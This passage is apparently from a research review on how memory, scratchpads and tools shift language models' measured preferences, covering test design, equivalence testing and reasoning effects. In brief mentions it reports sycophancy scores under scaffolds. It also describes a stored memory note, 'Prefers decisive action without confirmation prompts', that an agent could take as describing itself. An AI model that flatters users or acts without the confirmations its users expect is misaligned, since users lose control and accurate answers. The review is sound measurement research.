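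I find the figure of 38 instruments harder to interpret. The forced choice and the self-prediction gave almost identical average profiles (correlation 0.99), and the two points games agreed well (0.86). The forced choice had no positive relationship with either points game (0.01 and −0.29). So there are about three kinds of instrument, and adding 35 new variations on the forced choice would not be enough to reach 0.80.

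The kinds of instrument may also measure different things, since only the points games set an outcome against an instruction to collect points. Even perfectly accurate measurements of different things would disagree, and generalisability theory would count that disagreement as error. So although the 87.6 per cent shows that a profile from one instrument is a poor guide to what another would find, it doesn't show that models lack preferences.

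The average hides large differences between outcomes. G was 0.894 for human oversight, 0.769 for criticism, and zero for four outcomes, including weight deletion and memory across conversations. A zero means that the instruments could not reliably distinguish the models on that outcome. The models need not have been indifferent, since five models that disliked weight deletion equally would also produce a zero.

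Hung wrote the paper during a research sprint and did not run several planned parts. For example, Hung meant to vary the deployment context but held it at a single setting. All the scored prompts were single questions without saved notes or tools, so the study provides no evidence about their effects.

Hung's result only partly undermines a comparison of the same model with and without notes, because the researcher uses the same instrument both times and whatever it adds equally to both profiles cancels out. Noise between repeats can still affect the comparison, and notes may affect one instrument more than another. A researcher who finds a change with a forced choice should therefore look for it again with a different kind of instrument, such as one in which the model has to carry out its choice.

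Another approach is to fit one set of preferences to many instruments at once. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with 15 instruments, weighted so that those with the most questions don't dominate. For repeated games, it also estimates a bias towards repetition, to separate habit from preference. This makes good use of the data, but it assumes that a single set of preferences lies behind all the answers, which Hung's results give reason to doubt.

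### Small changes to the question

Results can also shift within a single test. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 opinion questions that pollsters had put to people in 15 countries. They reversed the order of the answers, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. Neither change affects what the question means, but the average shift was often larger than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

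In a second experiment, the models rated pairs of job application letters that expressed opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of six dimensions. So did changing the role in the prompt between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach. Khan and colleagues chose these roles because they thought all three should judge the letters alike. But a coach and a manager may look for different things in a letter, so some of the shift could be a sensible response to the change of role.

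Khan and colleagues also retested the finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. On a four-point scale that forced it to lean one way, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. When a fifth, neutral answer was available, it chose "No preference" for every pair of the 11 countries. They conclude that models largely construct such answers in response to the format. It's also possible that GPT-4o has a faint leaning that only a forced choice reveals, or that training has taught it to call all lives equal whenever it can.

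On either reading, adding a neutral option can make a preference disappear. An agent's scaffold may add such an option without anyone intending it. For example, an agent that can message the user has a third option, which is to ask which task to do.

### Five ways an aid can change a choice

Even a perfect test would record a different choice if the aid changed the options or what the model knew about them. The table lists the possibilities for the choice between sorting and metaphors, with a comparison that would help detect each one.

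| What the aid changes | Example | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A note says the user needs the sorted list today | Put the same fact in the question, with no memory store |
| Cost | A tool sorts the names instantly | Keep the tool, but require the model to sort by hand |
| Instructions | A note says to do sorting jobs first | Delete that sentence and keep the rest of the note |
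| Answer format | The agent answers with a tool call instead of a letter | Use tool calls in both conditions |
| The preference | The model now favours sorting for its own sake | See what remains after the other four comparisons |

A model that prefers to be useful will choose to sort a list once it learns that the user needs the list, and that preference hasn't changed. If putting this fact in the question has the same effect as putting it in a saved note, the memory store only delivered the information.

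Some notes are hard to classify this way. "You enjoyed sorting last time" is information about the model, but the model could also read it as a hint about how it should behave. A researcher could replace it with "Another assistant enjoyed sorting". If the second note has the same effect, the model is probably treating anyone's enjoyment as a recommendation of the task.

A tool's description can also contain instructions that are easy to overlook. If a scaffold introduces a sorting program with "Use this whenever you can", the program makes sorting easier, and the description is an instruction to sort.

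Adding a scaffold can also change the answer format, which is easy to overlook. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured safety scores, not preferences, for six models with and without three scaffolds. One scaffold split each question into smaller ones for separate calls to the model, which removed the multiple-choice options from most of those calls. Any comparison between that scaffold and a plain model was therefore also a comparison between two question formats. In a separate experiment, asking otherwise identical questions with and without answer options shifted several benchmark scores by 5 to 20 percentage points, though part of the gap may come from the different ways of scoring the two formats.

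No test directly detects a change in the preference itself. The best evidence would be a shift that survives the other four comparisons and extends to tasks the aid doesn't cover. For instance, notes about sorting names might also make the model choose Roman numerals more often. In people, a changed preference can outlast the circumstances that produced it. Persistence can't serve as a test here, because a model with fixed weights returns to its old choices as soon as the notes are removed from its input.

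### A crossed design

An experiment can switch memory, a scratchpad and tools on and off independently, which gives eight configurations. Every configuration uses the same pairs of tasks. Ten tasks make 45 pairs, and showing each pair ten times in each order takes 900 choices per configuration, or 7,200 in all. Each aid is on in half of these choices, so all 7,200 help to estimate the effect of every aid.

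Each choice should start in a new session with the memory store reset to the same contents, so that the agent can't continue a pattern from its earlier choices. The order of the trials matters too. Hung ran the entire design once before starting the second repeat, so that if the money ran out, whole repeats would be missing rather than scattered trials. With agents, this order would also keep a change made by the model's provider from affecting some configurations but not others.

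*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) uses the same pattern to study an agent that translates mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The researchers switched a translation model, feedback from the Lean compiler and search tools on and off. For the no-tools condition, they used a single answer from the model outside the agent program, reasoning that this was equivalent to an agent without tools. That would be risky in a preference study because the agent program has its own prompt and answer format, so the no-tools condition would differ from the others in more than its tools. A better no-tools condition would keep the agent program running and remove only the aids.

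Some models can't be tested with reasoning switched off, which rules out half of the design. Hung found that Gemini 3.1 Pro returned an error whenever a request switched its reasoning off. Researchers can still vary the memory and tools of such models.

A smaller plan is to test the bare model and then the model with each aid alone, which takes four configurations instead of eight. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a series of one-factor comparisons is usually enough to expose the first unsupported claim, though any result depends on the configuration used. This advice is reasonable for finding a fault in a coding agent, but it's less suitable here because real agents often have several aids at once, and the smaller plan never tests aids together.

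Whether aids combine in a simple way is an empirical matter. *SimSkill* (2026) tested two kinds of memory, one for knowledge and one for procedures, in an agent that sets up traffic simulations. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent solved 34 tasks without memory, 35 with the first kind, 37 with the second and 38 with both. The interaction is what the combination adds beyond the two separate effects:

38 − 37 − 35 + 34 = 0

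So the effects were additive. By contrast, *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that a memory method based on reflection improved accuracy significantly when the agent explored a branching tree of possible steps, but not when it made several separate attempts and kept the best. Both studies measured task performance, and preferences may behave differently.

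For the choice between sorting and metaphors, the eight configurations fit into one equation:

log-odds of choosing sorting = b₀ + b₁M + b₂S + b₃T + b₄MS + b₅MT + b₆ST + b₇MST ± α

M, S and T are 1 when memory, the scratchpad and tools, respectively, are on, and 0 when they are off. The separate effects of the aids are b₁ to b₃, the interactions between pairs of aids are b₄ to b₆, and b₇ is the additional effect of all three together, beyond their separate and pairwise effects. α is the position bias, as in Wang and colleagues' formula, but here each configuration has its own value.

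The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a model chooses sorting 50 per cent of the time without aids, 70 per cent with notes, 70 per cent with a tool and 90 per cent with both. In percentage points there is no interaction, because notes and the tool each add 20 points and together add 40. In log-odds, they each add 0.85 but together add 2.20, which leaves an interaction of 0.50. A researcher needs to choose the scale before seeing the results.

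Interactions between an aid and the model matter as much as those between aids. In Gringras's study, the scaffold that split up questions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points on a test of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, but raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points on the same questions. Averaging the two results would give a gain of one point, and a reader would conclude that the scaffold had almost no effect.

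### Controls for memory and tools

Switching memory on lengthens the input, indicates to the model that it has a past, gives it a new action and supplies particular facts, all at once.

To control for length and appearance, researchers can use neutral notes about something irrelevant, such as office opening hours, with the same number of words and in the same place under the same heading. No text is perfectly neutral, so it is better to use several different sets. Office notes, for example, might make a model more businesslike and so more willing to sort names.

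To isolate the effect of having a memory tool, a researcher can supply one that returns "saved" but stores nothing. *Memory in the Loop* (Khan and Lipizzi, 2026), a study of whether agents can recall facts from earlier in a conversation, used a similar method. In one condition, the program discarded near-duplicates but told the model it had saved them. The model got the same messages either way, so only the contents of the store differed. For a preference study, the tool would discard everything. The deception works only until the agent tries to read its notes, so the agent has to make the choice being measured before then.

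Khan and Lipizzi also tested a condition in which the model had no memory tool but was told that earlier messages would disappear from view. A preference study could adapt this by telling a model that a later session will have a record of its choice, without saving one. If that alone changes the choice, the model is responding to the prospect of a record rather than to its contents.

Full replay puts the entire history of earlier sessions into the input instead of selected or summarised notes. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) compared agents with no memory, full replay and several kinds of memory store, keeping the program, tools and the rest of the prompt the same. If replay and a summary change an agent's preferences equally, the history itself is probably responsible. If only the summary changes them, the cause is probably how the notes were selected or worded. A full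 history is usually much longer than a summary, so replay should also be compared with a neutral text of the same length to check for an effect of length alone.

Two of the checks in that study are worth copying. An automatic test confirmed that the facts an agent was supposed to remember did not appear elsewhere in its input, and agents without memory failed every task that depended on those facts. The researchers also recorded whether agents acted on a fact after the program had retrieved it. With one kind of store, agents used the correct, updated value in only 30 of 55 cases. So if a preference stays the same after someone adds notes, it might be stable, or the model might have ignored the notes. One way to tell is to ask a copy of the session a factual question about the notes.

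For tools, the matching control is a tool that helps with neither task, such as a currency converter when the model is choosing between sorting names and writing metaphors. The converter adds a description similar to a sorting tool's to the input and gives the model the same ability to make calls. If it changes the choice as much as a sorting tool does, the sorting tool's usefulness can't be the reason.

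### An invented example with a sorting tool

Suppose a researcher offers a model the choice between sorting and metaphors 200 times in each of three configurations. These numbers are invented.

| Configuration | Chooses sorting | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 30% | −0.85 |
| Currency converter | 32% | −0.75 |
| Sorting tool | 70% | 0.85 |

Log-odds are useful because a percentage has less room to move near 0 or 100. A shift of 0.85 in log-odds moves a model from 30 to 50 per cent, but from 80 to only about 90.

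The sorting tool shifts the log-odds by 1.69 compared with no tool, and the irrelevant tool shifts them by 0.09. The remaining 1.60, about 94 per cent of the total, depends on the tool's ability to sort. With 200 choices in each configuration, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that 1.60 is about 1.2 to 2.0, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain it.

A sorting tool makes sorting easier, but its presence may also suggest that the user wants something sorted. To separate these two effects, the researcher can leave the tool in place and tell the model that this particular list would have to be sorted by hand. Suppose the model now picks sorting 35 per cent of the time, a log-odds of −0.62. Making the job easier then accounts for 1.47 of the 1.69 shift in log-odds, or 87 per cent, and the suggestion accounts for most of the rest.

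So almost all of the shift comes from the tool's usefulness. Someone who compared only the first and last rows might have concluded that the model's preferences were unstable, when the task had only become easier.

### Comparing whole profiles

To compare whole profiles, researchers often use Spearman's correlation. If there are no ties, n options, and d is how many places an option moves,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

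Suppose a model ranks five tasks, with sorting last. After the researcher adds notes, sorting moves to first place and the other four each drop one place. The squared movements add up to 16 + 4, or 20, and the correlation is 1 − 120/120, which is zero. By this measure, the two rankings are unrelated, although only one task has moved relative to the others. If there were 20 tasks and the last one moved to first place, the correlation would be 0.71. The same kind of change lowers the correlation much more in a short list than in a long one, so it's important to report which options moved as well as the correlation.

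Noise also lowers a correlation. Hung's study included two models, Llama and Hermes, that started from the same weights and differed only in later training. Their profiles correlated at just 0.05. Hermes gave a valid answer to only 37 per cent of the scored questions, and its profile correlated poorly with every other model's. Hung notes that we can't tell from the data whether Hermes has a different profile, which later training could explain, or just a noisy one.

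Testing each configuration twice helps separate real changes in preference from noise. Suppose two tests of the bare model correlate at 0.8, and so do two tests of the model with notes. A correlation of 0.75 between the bare model and the one with notes is then almost as high as the noise allows. Dividing 0.75 by 0.8 gives an estimate of 0.94 for the correlation without noise. If the repeated tests of each configuration had correlated perfectly, the same 0.75 would have been evidence of a real change.

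It is hard to know in advance how many repeats this takes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends running a small pilot study across the conditions that will vary in real use, then calculating where the variance comes from. If results vary more between prompt wordings than between repeats, it is better to add wordings than repeats.

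### Showing that nothing changed

Finding no statistically significant difference between a bare model and an agent doesn't show that the preference is stable. Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that a small study can easily miss a real change, and that a significant difference in a very large study may be too small to matter. Lakens recommends deciding beforehand how large a change would matter, then testing whether the data rule out anything larger.

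The usual method is to run two one-sided tests. One checks whether the true change is above the lower limit, and the other whether it is below the upper limit. Both tests pass at the 5 per cent level exactly when the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between the limits. The table gives invented results for limits of plus and minus 5 percentage points.

| Change in choices of sorting | 90% interval | Conclusion |
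|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 to 3 | Equivalent, with no detectable change |
| +3 | 2 to 4 | A real change, but too small to matter |
| +12 | 8 to 16 | A real change that may matter |
| +4 | −4 to 12 | Not enough data to say |

Gringras found an example of the second row. A scaffold that lets a model alternate between reasoning and tool calls lowered average safety scores by 0.8 points, a drop that was statistically significant yet within the ±2-point limits Gringras had registered in advance. The last row is the dangerous one because an ordinary significance test would show "no significant difference" for it.

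In the earlier example, the currency converter raised the share of choices for sorting from 30 to 32 per cent. With 200 choices in each configuration, the 90 per cent interval runs from about −5.6 to 9.6 points. This rules out a change of 10 points but not one of 5. Ruling out 5 would take about 1,300 choices in each configuration if the true change is 2 points. The choices have to be independent, and a thousand repeats of one pair would provide little evidence about other tasks.

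A similar test works for rankings, except that the researcher wants to show that a correlation is high instead of near zero. Suppose two rankings of ten tasks correlate at 0.90. With the standard approximation for correlations, a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level can rule out true correlations only below about 0.69. If the rankings covered 40 tasks and had the same observed correlation, the test could rule out values below about 0.83. Ten tasks are therefore too few to support a strong claim of stability, even when the two rankings look almost identical.

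Setting the limits is a matter of judgment. When theory and practice give no guidance, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the researcher has the resources to detect. For preferences, a researcher with a small budget could then call an agent stable after a change that a better-funded researcher would have flagged. It is better to base the limits on the intended use. A shift of 5 percentage points in how often an agent picks sorting over metaphors may not matter to anyone, but the same shift in how often it picks a harmful task over a harmless one could matter.

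## Reasoning and scratchpads before a choice

A scratchpad is the easiest aid to test, because the main providers let researchers turn a model's reasoning on or off with a single setting. But researchers use the word "reasoning" for several setups, and a result from one may not hold for another.

| Condition | What the model does before it chooses | What happens to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | Nothing, since its first word is the choice | There is none |
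| Prompted reasoning | Writes an argument in its reply because the prompt asks for one | It stays in the conversation |
| Built-in thinking | Writes a separate passage, as its training has taught it to do | The scaffold often discards it after the reply |
| Notes file | Saves notes while working on earlier steps | The scaffold puts them back into the input at later steps |

Asking a model to reply with a single letter doesn't prevent built-in thinking, which comes before the visible reply. A researcher can therefore record an answer as immediate when it followed a thousand words of reasoning. Conversely, in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), a study of factual comparisons, Qwen3 models sometimes answered directly even though they were prompted to think.

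### How writing can change the choice

Suppose a model can choose between $5 for certain and a 10 per cent chance of $100. If it answers at once, it may take the $5. If it writes out its reasoning first, it will probably work out that the gamble is worth $10 on average, and take that instead. Reasoning can also lead the model, for example, to consider which task is more useful to the user, or to suspect that the question is a test.

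Reasoning can also commit a model to whatever it happened to write first. *Knowing the Facts* reports many cases in a sample of Qwen3's reasoning where the model seemed to settle on an answer before retrieving any numbers, then produced numbers to justify it. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) interrupts a model's reasoning partway and forces an answer, a method that could detect this in preference tests. If a model's choice after one sentence of reasoning nearly always matches its choice after twenty, the later sentences probably didn't determine the choice.

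Third, reasoning may make a model's choices less random without changing which option it prefers. Suppose each point a model writes has a 60 per cent chance of favouring metaphors over sorting. If the model writes one point and follows it, it picks metaphors 60 per cent of the time. If it writes five independent points and goes with the majority, it picks them 68 per cent of the time, and with 25 points, 85 per cent. The measured preference has then grown from 10 to 35 percentage points above an even split. But if the first point determines all the others, the figure stays at 60 per cent no matter how much the model writes.

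*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found a pattern like the majority example, but in questions about social bias rather than preference rankings. When models had to compare two options directly, reasoning strengthened their leanings and made them vary less across prompt wordings. It had little effect when the models judged each option separately. A researcher who measured only consistency might count this as an improvement, although the models had become more consistently biased.

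### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether reasoning makes preferences more coherent. It starts from the idea that a model which prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. If the model instead prefers B to improved A, its choices form a cycle, because it also prefers improved A to A and A to B.

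For each event taken from the collection by Mazeika and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions, forming a seven-step "ladder" with the original in the middle. For example, a ladder about owning a generator could run from a poor-quality one to an excellent one. GPT-5.5 checked 146 ladders, and the researchers kept 100.

They then compared every step with the same 30 statements from outside the ladder. Each pair got 20 trials, ten in each order, which makes 4,200 choices per ladder and 420,000 per model. For one ladder and one comparison statement, the result is a curve of seven win rates. The curve passes the strict monotonicity test if the win rate never falls as the steps improve:

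p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇

For example, a curve with win rates of 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.50, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 would pass. It would fail if the fifth rate were 0.45 instead of 0.60, because the model would have picked the fifth step nine times out of 20 and the worse fourth step ten times. A model's score is the percentage of its 3,000 curves that pass.

The table shows the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with reasoning both off and on. The last two columns come from a separate statistical test for a reliable upward trend in the choices along the ladder, allowing for small dips.

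| Model | Passes, reasoning off | Passes, reasoning on | Upward trend, off | Upward trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

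All three GPT-5.4 models improved greatly with reasoning. Nano with reasoning beat the full-size GPT-5.4 without it, and Mini beat the full-size model both with and without reasoning. This goes against Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models are more coherent. Outside the GPT-5.4 family, though, two models gained only a few points and GLM-4.5-Hybrid lost nearly nine, so the evidence that reasoning reduces incoherence in general comes mostly from one family.

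The pass rate also has the weakness that a flat curve passes. A model that picks the comparison statement in all 20 trials at every step scores 0 at all seven steps, so its curve never falls. An indifferent model that picks at random would pass only about once in 550 curves. Reasoning could therefore raise the pass rate by making answers less random, without making the model any more responsive to the ladder. The last two columns suggest that some of this happened, because the share of curves with a reliable upward trend fell in all six models.

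It can't be the whole explanation for Nano. With reasoning on, 58.2 per cent of its curves passed and 76.8 per cent trended upward, so at least 35 per cent must have done both. With reasoning off, no more than 25.3 per cent can have done both. Nano therefore did become more orderly in the way the researchers care about. For Mini and the full-size GPT-5.4, the same arithmetic doesn't settle the question.

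A flat curve can reflect coherent preferences, such as those of someone who would choose a large fall in global poverty over any generator, however good. Claude Opus 4.6 had rather flat curves, but when it compared two steps of the same ladder directly, it picked the better one at least 98 per cent of the time.

Nor does a failed curve mean that the model ignored the ladder. Ajayi and colleagues fitted this formula to 80 per cent of the pairs and used it to predict the choices in the rest:

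log-odds of picking the ladder statement = α + β(t − 4) + γ(c)

Here t is the step from 1 to 7, β is the effect of moving up one step, and γ(c) accounts for some comparison statements being harder to beat than others. Including the step improved the predictions for about 95 per cent of ladders. Models therefore usually respond to better outcomes, but many fail to do so at some point along the seven steps.

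### What changed besides the reasoning

Ajayi and colleagues changed the prompt along with the reasoning setting. With reasoning off, they told the model to respond with only "A" or "B". With reasoning on, they invited it to take its time and reason through the question, and they also turned on built-in thinking where the model had it. The gain could come from the invitation, the thinking or both. Running each prompt with thinking on and off would separate them. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) has a cleaner design for this purpose because it varies only the provider's reasoning setting, using 100 moral scenarios and five models.

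GPT-5.5 judged all six upward steps clearly valid in only nine of the 146 original ladders, and its result was inconclusive for another 115. The researchers kept inconclusive ladders if they passed the other checks, so some dips may come from steps that aren't really improvements. Such steps would lower the scores, but they don't explain why the scores rose with reasoning, since both settings used the same ladders.

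For the full-size GPT-5.4, reasoning raised the pass rate from 56 to 90 per cent on "life and species" but only from 7 to 10 per cent on religion. Ajayi and colleagues infer that reasoning brings out values a model already has rather than creating missing ones. That may be right, but their final set has four ladders on life and species and only one on religion, so the contrast could easily reflect a single badly written ladder.

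### Coherent in both settings, with different preferences

A model could score perfectly with reasoning on and off and still prefer different things in the two settings. For example, it might correctly rank a ladder of better and better kayaks in both settings, but prefer a horse to the best kayak in only one of them.

| Setting | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
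| Reasoning off | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Reasoning on | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Both curves pass, but at step 4 the model picks the ordinary kayak in 10 per cent of trials without reasoning and 80 per cent with it. Its preferences are coherent within each configuration but change between them. To find out whether this happens in practice, researchers have to compare the preferences themselves. Attitudes to risk are convenient for this because they can be described by a single number.

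### Risk and position

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered 12 models pairs of investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how much the return varies. For most of the study, the model had to choose with its first token. Buchanan and Foster describe the choices with this formula, where A is the option listed first:

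log-odds of picking A = α + κ[(μ(A) − μ(B)) − β(R(A) − R(B))], with R = σ² + μ²

β measures aversion to risk, α is position bias, and κ is how strongly the model responds to the portfolios themselves. A model with a high κ chooses almost deterministically.

All 12 models were risk averse. In the seven whose internal scores the researchers could read, the choice never depended on the portfolios' positions when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. The choice depended on position in 14 per cent of comparisons where the model had to trade return against risk, and in 42 per cent of comparisons where the two portfolios were about equally attractive.

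In an appendix, Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The position columns below show α converted to the share of trials in which a model would pick the first of two equally good portfolios.

| Model | Picks first, no reasoning | Picks first, with reasoning | β, no reasoning | β, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 93% | 0.0091 | 0.0050 |
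| Ministral 3 8B | 59% | 82% | 0.0114 | 0.0065 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 89% | 0.0079 | 0.0097 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58% | 24% | 0.0031 | 0.0039 |

Position bias grew in Llama, Gemma and Ministral, and Qwen3's bias switched to the second option. The response to the portfolios, κ, also rose in all four models, but in the first three the bias grew faster, so reasoning did not simply strengthen every influence on the choice equally. Dividing α by κ gives the extra return that would cancel out the advantage of coming first, with R held equal. That figure rose from 4.5 to 14.4 percentage points for Llama, 2.9 to 8.2 for Gemma and 3.9 to 6.4 for Ministral. An early commitment to the first option would produce this pattern, and Buchanan and Foster suggest that the written reasoning may rationalise the bias.

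The reversal in Qwen3 is weaker evidence. In another check without any reasoning, using a different sample of portfolio pairs moved the model's bias from 0.30 to −0.97, nearly as far as it moved with reasoning.

When asked to reason first, two models became less risk-averse and two became more so. Rewording the prompt can reduce risk aversion by at least as much as the two falls seen here. Without reasoning, a more compact prompt lowered Ministral's β from 0.0114 to 0.0043 and Llama's from 0.0091 to 0.0002. Asking for reasoning also changes the prompt, so the two falls may have little to do with the reasoning itself.

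Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found less position bias on average in models that reason before answering. Both results can be true, since many of the models Wang and colleagues tested were much larger and trained to reason, while Buchanan and Foster prompted small models to explain themselves.

Built-in thinking seems to move risk preferences in a consistent direction. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models on axioms of rational choice, such as the absence of cycles. Versions with thinking enabled satisfied the axioms more often. Some test questions gave the model an explicit goal, so part of this improvement may reflect better pursuit of that goal rather than more orderly preferences.

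Thinking also made the models more likely to choose the option with the higher average payoff. With thinking on, Qwen3 4B switched sharply from the certain sum to the gamble at about the point where the gamble became worth more on average, and a curve fitted to its choices showed almost no risk aversion. A model that was cautious in immediate answers would therefore become both more coherent and less risk averse with thinking on. Its preference may have changed, or it may have treated the question as an arithmetic problem. Dollar gambles are easy to treat this way because multiplying the prize by its probability gives an answer. For Buchanan and Foster's portfolios, no standard calculation determines how much extra return makes up for extra variation.

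### Shifts in a whole profile of values

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared whole profiles of stated values. They gave models survey questions linked to ten broad values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, tradition and achievement, and turned the answers into a score for each value.

With reasoning, the average score rose by 0.056 for hedonism and 0.047 for achievement, and fell by 0.014 for power. These shifts are modest compared with the average distance between people in the same space, which is 0.527, though that figure combines all ten values. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning favours "self-enhancement" and "conservation", but power is one of the self-enhancement values in Schwartz's theory, so its fall doesn't fit that conclusion well. Larger shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average.

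The age of the models also limits the finding. Zhang and colleagues plot the shift for four models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B Chat, which are both from 2023 and have no built-in thinking. For at least those two, the result concerns prompted reasoning in models few people would now use to run an agent.

The study also measured how easily circumstances move the values. The researchers put models in scenarios with varying amounts of economic pressure, social pressure, pressure from a hierarchy, or risk to the community, and recorded how far each value shifted. This gives a table of 40 sensitivities, and the square root of the sum of their squares is a measure of the total. It fell from 1.58 to 1.39 when the models reasoned, a drop of 12 per cent. (The paper puts the drop at 8 per cent, but it also says the figure agrees with its discount factor of 0.88, which implies 12.)

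Sensitivity to risk rose by 13 per cent, while the other three fell by 10 to 14 per cent. Similarly, Tak and colleagues found that with thinking on, even a prompt meant to induce mild fear stopped the model from gambling at all. In one example, the model works out that the gamble has the higher expected value, then writes that the user wants it to show fear, and declines. This looks more like following an instruction than being afraid. An agent's input may contain warnings or alarming documents, and a scratchpad could give that text more influence over the agent's choices while weakening the effect of other pressures. Neither study tested agents with tools or saved notes.

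### Notes kept while working

No published study seems to have tested whether a notes file kept across steps changes what an agent prefers. The nearest evidence concerns accuracy. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), agents manage log files that can be locked or unlocked, and an agent's note that a file is unlocked can become outdated when an event locks the file shortly afterwards. Reasoning at the current step did not clearly improve accuracy more when such notes stayed in the input than when they did not.

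Results from single questions may not hold for agents that keep notes, because notes persist between questions. An arbitrary early argument affects only one choice if the scaffold discards built-in thinking after each reply, but it can affect every later choice in the task if the agent saves it. For example, instructions reproduced in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) tell the agent to write down significant decisions and opinions, because "mental notes" don't survive a restart. Saved notes can also carry a user's claims into later conversations, as *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes.

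An agent with a notes file could therefore look very consistent within one run but differ from one run to the next. If its first choice between sorting and metaphors is nearly random and it records that choice with a reason, it may repeat the choice for the rest of the run. A model in Tagliabue and Dung's virtual rooms might similarly keep following its own record.

Starting many fresh runs would expose the problem, and swapping the notes between runs would help explain it. The researcher could give one new copy of the agent the notes from a run that chose sorting, and another copy the notes from a run that chose metaphors. If each copy continues the pattern in its notes, the apparent preference came from the notes.

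## Memory carried between sessions

A memory store, unlike a notes file kept for a single task, can carry a remark into quite different work months later.

### Four steps from a remark to a choice

Suppose a user thanks an agent for sorting a list of names. The table uses invented examples to show the four steps by which memory of that remark can affect a later choice.

| Step | What happens | Effect on a later choice |
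|---|---|---|
| Writing | "Thanks, I needed that today" becomes "User values sorted lists" | One day's need looks like a lasting wish |
| Summarising | Several such notes merge into "Prioritise sorting" | A wish becomes an instruction |
| Retrieving | The scaffold finds the notes that contain the word "sorting" | Notes about metaphors stay out of the input |
| Acting | The model applies the note when offered sorting or metaphors | It picks sorting, though this user may not care |

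When agents write memories, they mainly lose evidence. *HabitusMem* (2026), a paper on how agents learn what users like, points out that memory systems store claims without their basis, so a preference that a user has confirmed many times looks the same as one the agent guessed from a single purchase. Summarising removes more information, and *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, warns that turning episodes into general lessons can remove the exceptions.

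Retrieval can change an agent's choices even if nobody edits a note. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, describe a formula that gives each note a weight w depending on the time t since the scaffold last retrieved it:

w = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

η sets how slowly notes fade and κ sets the shape of the curve. If η is 10 days and κ is 1, a note retrieved yesterday has a weight of 0.90 and one last retrieved 20 days ago has a weight of 0.14. Since each retrieval resets the clock, an agent that happens to sort names this week keeps its sorting notes fresh while its notes about metaphors fade.

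A researcher can test whether a note affected a choice by repeating the choice without it. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) builds this check into an agent. The program generates the answer again without each memory the agent cited and measures how much the answer's usefulness changes. *DriftGuard* (2026) also compares paired runs, and it scores the effect on the agent's next action separately from the effect on the rest of the task. Removing one note at a time can miss the combined effect of several notes. If two notes both contain advice to sort, deleting either one may change nothing, even if deleting both would change the choice.

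### Whose preference a note records

A memory store holds three kinds of information: facts ("the list has eighty names"), the user's preferences ("the user likes short answers") and notes about the agent's own conduct ("I chose metaphors last time and it went well"). Following a stored user preference does not mean that the agent's own preferences have changed, just as a travel agent can book aisle seats for a client without coming to like them.

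*RPMem* (2026) gave a model two histories that differed only in how the user liked to learn Python. After ten more turns, the model recommended audiobooks with one history and printed books with the other. Its answer to an unrelated question about car rental was the same with both. The model remembered what the user wanted, and nothing in the result suggests that the model itself had come to prefer audiobooks.

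Memory stores don't always separate the user's preferences from the agent's. A memory-writing prompt in *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) has the model label each entry as a fact, preference, intention, rule or other. The label "preference" doesn't specify whose preference it is, so the model has to include that in the entry's text and can easily omit it. In the experiments in *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), the model wrote a note about a user that begins "Prefers decisive action without confirmation prompts". Because the phrase has no subject, the model could read it in a later session as a description of the agent.

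### Private habits in professional tool calls

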